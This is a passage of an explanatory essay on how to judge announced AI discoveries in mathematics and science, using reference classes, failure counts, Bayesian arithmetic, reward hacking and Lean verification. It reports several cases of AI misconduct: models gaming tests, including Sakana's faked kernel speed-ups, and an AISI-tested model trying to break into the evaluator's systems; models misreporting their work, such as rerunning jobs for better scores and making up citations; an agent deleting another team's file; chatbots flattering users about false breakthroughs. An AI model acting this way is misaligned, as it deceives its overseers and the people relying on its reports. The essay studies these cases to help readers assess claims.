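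"Open problems" vary greatly in difficulty. Feng and colleagues explain that an "open" label on Bloom's Erdős site means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. By contrast, the ten problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. First Proof was a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine reports that AI models solved more than half of them in February 2026, with varying amounts of human help.

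The system and the date matter because a newer model may be able to do what an older one could not. The announcer matters partly because only some announcers publish their failures. OpenAI described its August results as a selection. Willison (2026) noticed that the company gave the cost of each solution, under $2,000, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. A mathematician posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour of about 500 attempts, which would make the success rate 2%. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had run a model on all ten First Proof problems and published its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

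When the number of attempts is unknown, a reference class built from the successes one has heard of leaves out the failures. The mathematician Terence Tao described these successes to Quanta Magazine as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". They also come disproportionately from a few well-known lists. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims about open problems, looked closely at 50 and found that 14 were explicitly Erdős problems. It presents its results as evidence of what people claim, not as a count of what AI has solved. The research group Epoch AI has assembled a fixed set of unsolved problems partly to supply what its *About FrontierMath* calls a "denominator", so that people can see how common successes are among problems that matter.

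### Runs with a known number of attempts

A few teams have said how many problems they tried. Their success rates differ by a factor of almost 20, and they didn't all define success the same way.

| Run | Problems tried | Successes | Rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 | 23 | 34% | A better answer than the best known |
| Aletheia on Erdős problems, December 2025 | 700 | 13 | 1.9% | A correct answer to the intended question, new or not |
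| AlphaProof Nexus on Erdős problems, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | A Lean proof of a faithful formal statement |
| AlphaProof Nexus on integer sequences, May 2026 | 492 | 44 | 8.9% | A Lean proof of a correctly stated, unproven conjecture |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% | Reported progress, including special cases |

These rates measure how likely a system is to solve a problem someone gives it. They are not the prior for an announced result, which is the probability that a result is right given that somebody has announced it. A system could solve 2% of the problems it tries and still be right every time it announces a solution, as long as it announces no solution to the rest.

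The two runs on Erdős problems show how different these questions can be. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary language. Of the 200 answers that passed its own checking stage and that graders could judge, 31.5% were technically correct and only 6.5% correctly answered the intended question. If DeepMind had announced every answer that passed the system's own check, about 15 in 16 would have been wrong or failed to answer the intended question. Before publishing, DeepMind had mathematicians cut the list to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely. After that, mistakes in the mathematics were no longer the main worry. Feng and colleagues once counted nine of the surviving solutions as new, but the figure eventually fell to four. Every reduction came about because it was hard to establish what was already in the literature.

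The other run used AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind agent that has to write its proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) gave it 353 Erdős problems and allowed up to 3,000 rounds of attempts on each. It solved nine, a success rate close to Aletheia's. But Lean had rejected the faulty proofs before anyone read them, and experts then checked that each formal statement matched the original conjecture. They had to correct the wording of two, and the agent then proved the corrected versions too. A reader told of one of these nine results could therefore start with a very high prior that it is correct, even though the agent failed on 97% of the problems.

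The system's failed attempts also suggest what it might have presented as proofs if nothing had stopped it. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best attempts on a sample of unsolved problems. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, and it kept doing so when told not to. For several problems, it relied on theorems that it had made up but said were in the literature. A hurried reader could miss either flaw in a paper written in ordinary language.

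Counting failures also raises the cost per solution. The team reports spending a few hundred dollars per problem. If failures cost about as much as successes, each solution cost about 39 times that, or roughly $10,000. Two of the nine solutions settled parts of a problem open since 1970, and $10,000 may still be cheap for that.

### OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026

OpenAI made the largest single addition to the record on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts reported progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). It also said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI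 just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). It published the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke the total down. OpenAI claimed complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases to another 27%. That makes roughly 234 claimed complete solutions, or 6% of the problems tried, so 6% is a better estimate than 9% of the chance that the model would fully solve a given problem. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Such large differences within one company are a reason to check which problems a success rate covers before using it.

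The most celebrated manuscript concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edge of the strip. The model proved that there are none in the outer eighth on either side. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it is a poor guide to what a single prompt produces. The proof of the full hypothesis in November confirmed the result for the zeta function by a different route.

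OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. By October 10 the company had repaired 14 more manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

It is easy to turn these numbers into an error rate and get it wrong. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%. Adding the repaired manuscripts gives 2.4%, but a paper with a repairable gap usually still has a true theorem. Neither figure is the probability that a random manuscript is wrong, because both count only errors that somebody had found. If *e* is the share of manuscripts that are fatally wrong and *d* is the share of those that readers have caught so far, then

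share withdrawn = *e* × *d*

and so *e* is 0.4% divided by *d*. Had readers caught every fatal error on the first day, 0.4% of the manuscripts would be wrong. If they caught one in 20, the share would be about 8%, and if they caught one in 100, about 42%. The first day's withdrawals fit all of these, so they put a floor under the error rate and almost no ceiling above it. Few people could have read much of 722 research papers in a day, and those who tried probably began with the famous problems.

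The three withdrawals are also closer to one observation than to three, since they had a single cause. Papers that depend on one another fail together, and the release has other such groups. One manuscript answers Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the same release. If, for illustration, each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that the full argument is sound would be 73%. A prior for a random manuscript is therefore too high for one that depends on several others.

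If people are reading the papers, more time without new withdrawals is also evidence. On November 12, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, still counted only three withdrawn papers, none of which had come with Lean code. Five more weeks had presumably raised *d* a good deal. But the post also said that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret the Lean code that accompanied about 45% of the papers, although its author had no reason to expect failures.

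A random audit would provide far more evidence than waiting. If specialists drew 60 manuscripts at random, checked each one thoroughly and found no fatal errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the manuscripts were fatally wrong. If the fatal error rate were 5%, the chance of finding none in a sample of 60 would be 0.95^60, which is less than 5%. The sample would have to be random, because papers that readers found interesting would be poor evidence about the rest.

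Until someone does that, a prior for a manuscript without a checked formal proof must be partly a judgement. It should be well above 31.5%, the share of Aletheia's answers that were technically correct, because OpenAI's model was newer and the company released results for fewer than one in ten of the problems tried. It should also be well below 99.6%, the share that survived the first day. About 85% or 90% seems reasonable for the theorem as stated.

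### Breakthroughs reported by chatbot users

The prior is far lower when the announcement comes from someone whom a chatbot has persuaded of a breakthrough. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times on a corporate recruiter near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a mathematical framework that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. He finally described the idea to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. A month earlier, Julie Jargon had reported in The Wall Street Journal on a man who asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel. ChatGPT encouraged him instead, and he was later hospitalized.

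Nobody knows how many people have wrongly believed they made a scientific breakthrough with a chatbot's help, so any prior is a guess. A LessWrong post of September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, points out that many more people have been fooled in this way than have made a real discovery. If one in 10,000 such claims is true, passing a check with a likelihood ratio of 100 would leave a claim about 1% likely to be true. The chatbot's enthusiasm has a ratio close to 1, since chatbots tend to praise good and bad ideas alike. Fifty reassurances in one conversation add almost nothing to the first, because whatever made the first one wrong is still present. The post recommends asking a different model for a critical assessment in a fresh conversation, which removes at least some of the shared cause of error.

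The kind of software behind these cases has also helped produce genuine results, so "found with a chatbot" is too broad a class. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on whether a widely used optimization method devised by Yurii Nesterov always settles on a best answer, a question that had been open for 42 years. ChatGPT "kept giving me incorrect proofs", he told Quanta Magazine. He checked each one, kept the parts that were right and fed them back. After about 12 hours of work he had a proof for a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result. Ryu could recognize a wrong proof and expected to see many, whereas the recruiter had to ask the chatbot whether its own ideas were sound. When a stranger announces a discovery made with a chatbot, the first thing to find out is whether someone involved was able to recognize bad answers and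 rejected them.

### Combining classes that disagree

Reference classes sometimes give different priors because the reader is missing a fact. Suppose a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, and it is unclear whether specialists have examined the solution. Suppose also that 90% of examined solutions are right (a figure chosen for illustration) and 6.5% of unexamined ones are, as in Aletheia's run. A reader who thinks the two possibilities equally likely should take the average, about 48%, but hardly any actual claim of this kind deserves that prior. Asking the company whether specialists have examined the solution would move the figure to 90% or 6.5%, so it is better to ask than to refine the average.

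In other cases the reader knows which classes a claim belongs to, but the most similar class has few members. A narrow class is more relevant and a broad one is more reliable. A standard compromise is to treat the broad class as if it supplied a fixed number of extra cases:

$$\text{prior} = \frac{s + k\,b}{n + k}$$

Here *s* of the *n* claims in the narrow class were true, *b* is the success rate in the broad class, and *k* is the number of cases the broad class counts for. For example, if three of a new system's four earlier claims held up, compared with 10% of AI claims in its field, and *k* is 10, the prior is (3 + 1)/(4 + 10), or 29%. If the system's record grows to 30 true claims out of 40, the prior rises to 62%, and the broad class matters less with each further claim. A reader who thinks that systems in the field differ greatly should choose a smaller *k*, because other systems'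 results are then weaker evidence about this one.

A third approach starts with the odds for the broad class and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each feature that distinguishes the new claim, such as a reputable announcer, published code or a recent model. This goes wrong when the features usually occur together. Large AI companies are more likely than lone users to have recent models and to publish code, so multiplying three separate ratios may count much the same advantage three times.

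### When the record goes out of date

A reference class is useful only while new claims resemble the old ones, and AI systems have changed too fast for that to last long. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd was more optimistic than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

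Todd's findings on faster progress bear on only one part of a prior, which is how likely a system is to find a result that is true. Someone who thought in 2025 that an AI had almost no chance of proving a major theorem needed to revise that within a year, but better models don't change whether a conjecture is true. The correction isn't always upwards, either. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, so a reader can expect more from the systems and still discount what their makers say about them.

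The record can also contain errors, because people judged which earlier answers were correct. TheoPhysEval, a test that Chandra and colleagues published in October 2026, consists of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers had at first looked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions.

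As systems improve, cases where the AI is right and the official answer is wrong should make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose that a model is right 98% of the time, the official answers are right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The model will be right and the official answer wrong in 3.9% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 1.9%. When exactly one of them is wrong, the official answer will be the wrong one about two times in three. If the model were right only half the time, that share would be just 4%. Assuming that the AI is wrong whenever it disagrees with the official answer is therefore a sound rule of thumb for weak systems, but it can become false without anyone noticing as systems improve. Human graders can also disagree with each other. When five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to Erdős problem 1051, four accepted it and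 one did not, and debate failed to resolve the disagreement.

The natural remedy for an outdated record is to give recent cases more weight. A simple rule is to halve a case's weight for every *h* months of its age, so that a case *a* months old has the weight

$$w = 2^{-a/h}$$

The weighted totals then replace *s* and *n* in the formula for combining classes. Suppose a company made eight claims a year ago, one of them true, and four in the past few weeks, three of them true. Counting all 12 equally gives a success rate of 33%. With *h* set to six months, each old claim has a weight of one quarter, so the record amounts to 3.25 successes in six cases, or 54%. Six months is reasonable for judging what AI systems can do, given how often companies release new ones. A company's habits in describing its results probably change more slowly, so *h* should be longer for judging those.

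Setting *h* too low discards most of the evidence. At one month, the eight older claims in the example would have almost no weight, and the estimate would be 75%, based on only four cases. With three successes in four, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. If one of the three successes then turned out to be a mistake, the estimate would drop to 50%. Including the broad class from earlier, with its 10% success rate and *k* of 10, makes the estimate less sensitive to such a mistake. It would start at 29% and fall to 21%.

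People have also had the least time to check recent claims, so a rule that favours recent claims favours unexamined ones. Some of last month's apparent successes are mistakes that nobody has found yet. It is safer to count a claim as a success only after it has passed a check that would probably have exposed an error. Large releases can also be overcounted. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came from one model and one decision about what to publish, so for predicting what a different company's model will do, they are much closer to one case than to 722.

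## Allowing for many attempts, weak tests and the wish to impress

An AI discovery has usually passed a test, such as a review, a laboratory measurement or a benchmark, before the public hears of it. Passing is good evidence only if wrong results seldom pass. That depends on the test, on how many wrong results the system submitted to it, and on whether the system or its maker was looking for any way to pass.

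### How many accepted results are false

A test's *false-acceptance rate* is the share of wrong results that it lets through. Suppose a system makes *N* attempts and a share *p* of them give right answers. The test has a false-acceptance rate of *a* and never rejects a right answer. It therefore accepts *pN* right answers and *a*(1 − *p*)*N* wrong ones, and the share of accepted results that are false is

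$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p + a(1-p)}$$

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October 2026 release. With that many attempts and an illustrative false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, the share of accepted results that are false depends on how many attempts truly succeed. If 5% succeed, the test accepts 200 right answers and about four of the 3,800 wrong ones, so about 2% of the accepted results are false. If only 0.1% succeed, the test accepts four right answers and about four wrong ones, so half of the accepted results are false. The share is higher in the second case because the problems are much harder, even though the test is equally good at catching errors.

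The number of attempts cancels out of the formula, but a reader who sees only the successes still needs it. When nearly all attempts fail, about *aN* wrong results pass the test, however few correct ones there are. If a company announces *A* results, the share that are false is roughly *aN*/*A*. For ten announced results and the same test, that is 1% after 100 attempts, 5% after 500 and 40% after 4,000. Nobody outside OpenAI could calculate this share for its ten results of August 2026, because it didn't disclose the failures. That mattered less than usual, because the results came with Lean versions, as Willison noted, and Lean's false-acceptance rate is far below 0.1%.

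Repeated attempts at one problem are more dangerous than single attempts at many. If a system submits *k* different wrong answers to the same problem, and the test accepts each with probability *a* independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*. If *a* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% after 1,000 answers and 95% after 3,000. If AlphaProof Nexus had submitted a wrong answer in each of its 3,000 permitted rounds, a reviewer who missed one error in 1,000 would have accepted a wrong answer to nearly every Erdős problem the system tried.

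### Ioannidis on false research findings

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) applied this arithmetic to whole fields of science. Researchers test many possible relationships, such as whether a gene affects a disease, and only some are real. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, 5% of the unreal ones pass the test. If, for example, one relationship in 100 is real and studies detect 80% of the real ones, then 10,000 studies would produce 80 true findings and 495 false ones, so about 86% of the findings would be false even if every researcher followed the rules.

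Ioannidis also allowed for selective reporting and a flexible choice of analysis. He wrote *u* for the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive for these reasons. According to the table in *Correction* (Ioannidis, 2022), this raises the false-acceptance rate from *a* to *a* + *u*(1 − *a*). Even a small *u* matters a great deal when the test is good. In the example of 4,000 attempts, a *u* of 1% would raise the false share from 2% to 17% if 5% of attempts truly succeed, and from 50% to 92% if 0.1% do. Even a perfect test would lower those shares only to 16% and 91%.

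Ioannidis listed other conditions that make a finding less likely to be true, including financial interests and many teams chasing the same result. The main remedy is for someone else to repeat the work. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, showed how much this helps. They also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently. In the example of the 10,000 studies, one positive study makes a relationship 14% likely to be real, a second independent one raises this to 72%, and a third to 98%.

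The main objection to Ioannidis's paper is that it partly assumes its conclusion. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims were false than many people suspected. But they pointed out that his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that even a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, can provide at most modest support for a finding. Anyone who starts with such a model will conclude that most findings are false. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that his examples gave findings a 0.1% to 85% chance of being true, depending on the study's design, and that his equations work for any significance threshold, with or without bias.

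The objection weakens the claim in the 2005 paper's title more than it weakens the formula. Whether most findings are false depends on the values of *p*, *a* and *u*, and nobody had measured *u* across medicine. For the same reason, it doesn't follow that most AI discoveries are false because most medical findings might be. Lean accepts far fewer than 5% of wrong proofs, while a chatbot asked whether a user's theory is sound may accept far more than 5% of wrong theories.

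### Tests that the system can exploit

The discussion so far has assumed that a test's false-acceptance rate is fixed. It isn't fixed when developers reward a system for passing the test, or let it keep changing its answer until the score improves. The score goes up whether the system finds a better answer or a flaw in the scoring. Unless another check distinguishes the two, the search will settle on whichever it finds first. Researchers call exploiting such flaws *reward hacking*.

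Suppose that each round of a search finds a right answer with probability *g* and a flaw in the test with probability *x*, and that the search stops at the first answer that passes. The share of passes that are false is then about *x*/(*x* + *g*). If the chance of finding a flaw is 1 in 10,000 per round and the chance of a right answer is 1 in 100, as it might be on an easy problem, only about 1% of passes are false. If the problem is so hard that the chance of a right answer is 1 in 100,000, about 91% of passes are false. A test that has worked well for years on routine problems can therefore be almost useless for discoveries. More computing power doesn't change the share, because it speeds up the search for flaws just as much as the search for answers.

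If a problem has no solution, any answer that passes the test is wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking exercise that a configuration mistake had made impossible. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the model eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Every model in that analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability.

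NIST, the US standards institute, links the problem to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model may learn to exploit loopholes in training and keep doing so in evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has published a figure for tasks of eight hours or more. At least 16% of the runs that appeared to succeed involved cheating, according to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. For someone reading an announcement, this is more useful than a share of all runs would be.

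### Sakana's hundredfold speed-up

The Japanese company Sakana AI made this mistake in February 2025 when it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana AI reported that the system could translate more than 90% of the operations it tried from PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and could make about 75% of them faster than PyTorch's own versions. The company also claimed speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 401*).

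Users of the social network X soon tried the kernels. One found that the system made training three times slower, and Lucas Beyer, who worked at OpenAI, traced the problem to a subtle error in Sakana's code (Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reprints the story). The system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the evaluation program's check for correct output, so a kernel could record a fast time without doing the computation.

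In a correction that appears in *AI CUDA Engineer*, a page of notes on the affair, Sakana credited a user called main_horse with the discovery. The company said it had closed many of the loopholes and would revise its paper, and that the system could find other exploits too. It also apologised to readers, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real gain closer to 10% to 100% (Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*). A 100% gain means twice as fast, so the best speed-up had fallen from a hundredfold to about twofold.

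The company's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass the checks of an existing benchmark, KernelBench, with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. It also introduces a stricter benchmark that tests kernels under more varied conditions.

Fake results tend to be concentrated among the most impressive ones, which is also where companies look for something to announce. Suppose that of 1,000 kernels, 500 are actually up to twice as fast as before, one is actually 50 times as fast, and 20 exploit the test and appear at least 50 times as fast. Fewer than 4% of the apparent improvements are fake, but 20 of the 21 that appear at least 50 times as fast are. A company that checked a random sample of its kernels could honestly believe its test was sound and still announce a fake. It needs to check the best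 results individually, and more carefully than the rest.

### What a model's own report is worth

A model usually writes the first account of its own work, and it may leave out the facts a reader most needs. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

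Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method also made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. When they stopped making progress, both models repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, so the scores they reported were inflated. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would happen, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

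Picking the best of several runs inflates a score because training runs vary by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true value. A reader could correct for that if the model reported all ten. Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so checking each sentence would not have exposed the problem. Epoch tested only one research problem, which is enough to show that models do this but not how often.

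The security company Gray Swan has measured how often agents cheat on a wider range of tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

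A reader can use such a rate to estimate the likelihood ratio of a model's report of success. If the model always reports success when it has succeeded, and also reports it in a fraction *h* of the cases where it has failed, the ratio is 1/*h*. The table uses each model's cheating rate as a first estimate of *h* and applies the resulting ratio to a claim with an illustrative prior of 10%.

| Model | Cheating rate | Likelihood ratio of "I succeeded" | Posterior from a 10% prior |
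|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 125 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 24 | 73% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 12.5 | 58% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 2.0 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 1.6 | 15% |

For a discovery claim, most of these ratios are probably too high. Honest mistakes also produce false reports of success, and a model has more reason to cheat on a problem it can't solve. For instance, if Opus 5.5 cheated only on the fifth of runs that were too hard for it, its cheating rate on those runs would be about 20%, and the ratio would drop from 24 to 5. On the other hand, Gray Swan counts some behaviour that doesn't involve a false result, such as crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using.

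None of this matters if the final check is one that cheating can't defeat, such as multiplying two claimed factors.

Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for such a check. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention it in their written reasoning. If cheating models deny it half the time and honest ones always do, a denial only doubles the odds that the model was honest.

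Adding more agents can make things worse, because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. So if a company reports that many agents arrived at the same result, a reader should ask whether those agents could see each other's work.

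### The announcer's incentives

Companies have reason to want a result to be true, because the publicity from a discovery helps to attract customers, staff and investors. Sakana had already raised hundreds of millions of dollars when it made its claim. Rivalry also affects when companies announce results, and a company in a hurry has less time to check them. Willison pointed out that OpenAI's ten results appeared a few days after Anthropic had announced its discoveries in cryptography, and called them OpenAI's "turn to flex".

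Competition would raise the risk of error even if every company were careful. Suppose ten companies work on the same problem, and each has a 1% chance of producing a wrong solution that convinces its own staff. The chance that at least one does is nearly 10%, and that company will be the one in the news.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 shows how much freedom a company has in choosing the numbers it reports. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies of the announcement that the Internet Archive had saved during the day. OpenAI changed Astra's reported hallucination rate, which is how often it makes things up, from 4.2% to 2% in under three hours and had changed it back by the next evening. It also lowered the score it reported for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 on a test of hard mathematics from 87.8% to 78%, then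 raised it to 83%.

OpenAI said that most such figures vary by a few points with the exact settings, and that it had corrected them to give its best estimates. An outside specialist, Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, which fits this explanation. But two Stanford researchers told Forlini that AI companies in general can rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores, and that OpenAI had published too little about its hallucination test for anyone to judge it. The choice of settings can matter more than any of these corrections, and a company can choose which accurate figure to put first. For example, the organisation behind another test, ARC-AGI-3, measured Astra at 99.9% with an especially powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set.

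A company's announcement should still count as evidence when the company wants publicity, though as weaker evidence, because such a company is also keen to announce its true results. Suppose a company would announce 90% of its true results and 5% of its false ones, so that an announcement has a likelihood ratio of 18. If its eagerness doubles the second figure to 10%, the ratio falls to 9. An announcement would then raise the probability of a claim from 10% to 50%, instead of to 67%.

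The discount should be smaller when outsiders will soon check the claim. Suppose a company gains *G* from an announcement and loses *L* if the result is wrong and somebody shows this, which happens with probability *d* when it is wrong. If the company's own confidence in the result is *q*, its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*dL*, so announcing pays only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{G}{dL}$$

If the harm to a company from being caught in an error is 20 times the benefit of announcing, and outsiders would catch 90% of errors, the company should wait until it is about 94% confident. If they would catch only 10%, it needs to be just 50% confident, and if they would catch 5% or fewer, it benefits from announcing however doubtful the result is. Releasing the proof, the code or a sample for other laboratories to test makes errors easier to catch, so it indicates that the company is confident, even before anyone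 has looked at the evidence.

A company can be confident in a result and still be wrong. Outsiders could test Sakana's kernels, but the company still relied on a faulty evaluation and announced speed-ups that were shown to be wrong within days. The argument also assumes that a company suffers for being wrong, but a large company may lose little if its vice-president can delete the post.

Some parts of a company's statement deserve more trust than others. Outsiders can check a theorem, but usually not how many attempts failed or how long staff spent guiding the model. Admissions that hurt the company are more believable than boasts, because it has little reason to invent them. Ha's estimate of 10% to 100% was much better evidence about Sakana's system than the original claim, even though it was preliminary and came from the same company.

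### What to ask the announcer

Most of these problems are easier to deal with when the announcer publishes a few facts about how it got the result. Ioannidis (2014), in *How to Make More Published Research True*, recommends similar habits for scientists, among them registering studies in advance and sharing data. For an AI discovery, the most useful questions are:

- How many problems or candidates did the system try, and how many times did it try each one?
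- What happened to the failures? Wrong results that passed an early check are especially informative, because they help to show how many wrong results could have passed the later ones.
- Who chose the results to announce, and by what rule? The best of 1,000 scores needs much more checking than one chosen at random.
- What did people do, and did an expert throw out bad answers along the way?
- What did the whole project cost, including the failures?
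- Did the team fix the test, and the score that would count as success, before seeing any results? If it could choose afterwards among 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-acceptance rate, a worthless method would pass at least one of them 64% of the time.

When a group won't say how many attempts it made, readers can use the cost of each attempt to put a rough limit on the number. Suppose a group announces ten results that passed a test with a false-acceptance rate of 0.1%, and each attempt cost $2,000. For half of the results to be false, the group would have had to make about 5,000 attempts, costing $10 million. A large AI company could afford that, so readers can't rule it out, but a university group almost certainly couldn't.

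## Checking a theorem

People check a proof either by reading it or by writing it as code and having a program check every step. An expert who reads a proof may also see why the theorem is true, whether it matters and whether the idea is new. But readers skip steps that look routine and miss errors. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first thought one of its First Proof attempts was probably correct and had to reconsider after experts criticised it.

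AI reviewers miss errors too. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an algebra paper, had been through several AI reviews when its author asked GPT-5.6-Sol to rewrite it in Lean. On the second day, the rewriting exposed gaps in two arguments, which none of the reviews had found, and the model repaired both. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that puts papers into Lean with their authors' help, and reports tests on its own team's work. In one paper, all 12 results held up exactly as printed. In another, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

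Lean can find such errors because its kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If the kernel works properly, an accepted proof contains no wrong step, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for readers to expect them. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people some 20 years. In 2026 Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). The lack of a Lean proof is therefore a stronger reason for caution than it once was. OpenAI warned in the notes to its October 2026 release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

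"Checked in Lean" can describe very different amounts of checking. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to trick the user or exploit bugs. It recommends stronger checks for the malicious category, in which it includes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed (Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*). In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about such a proof: whether the formal statement matches the one in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

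### Does the formal statement match the words?

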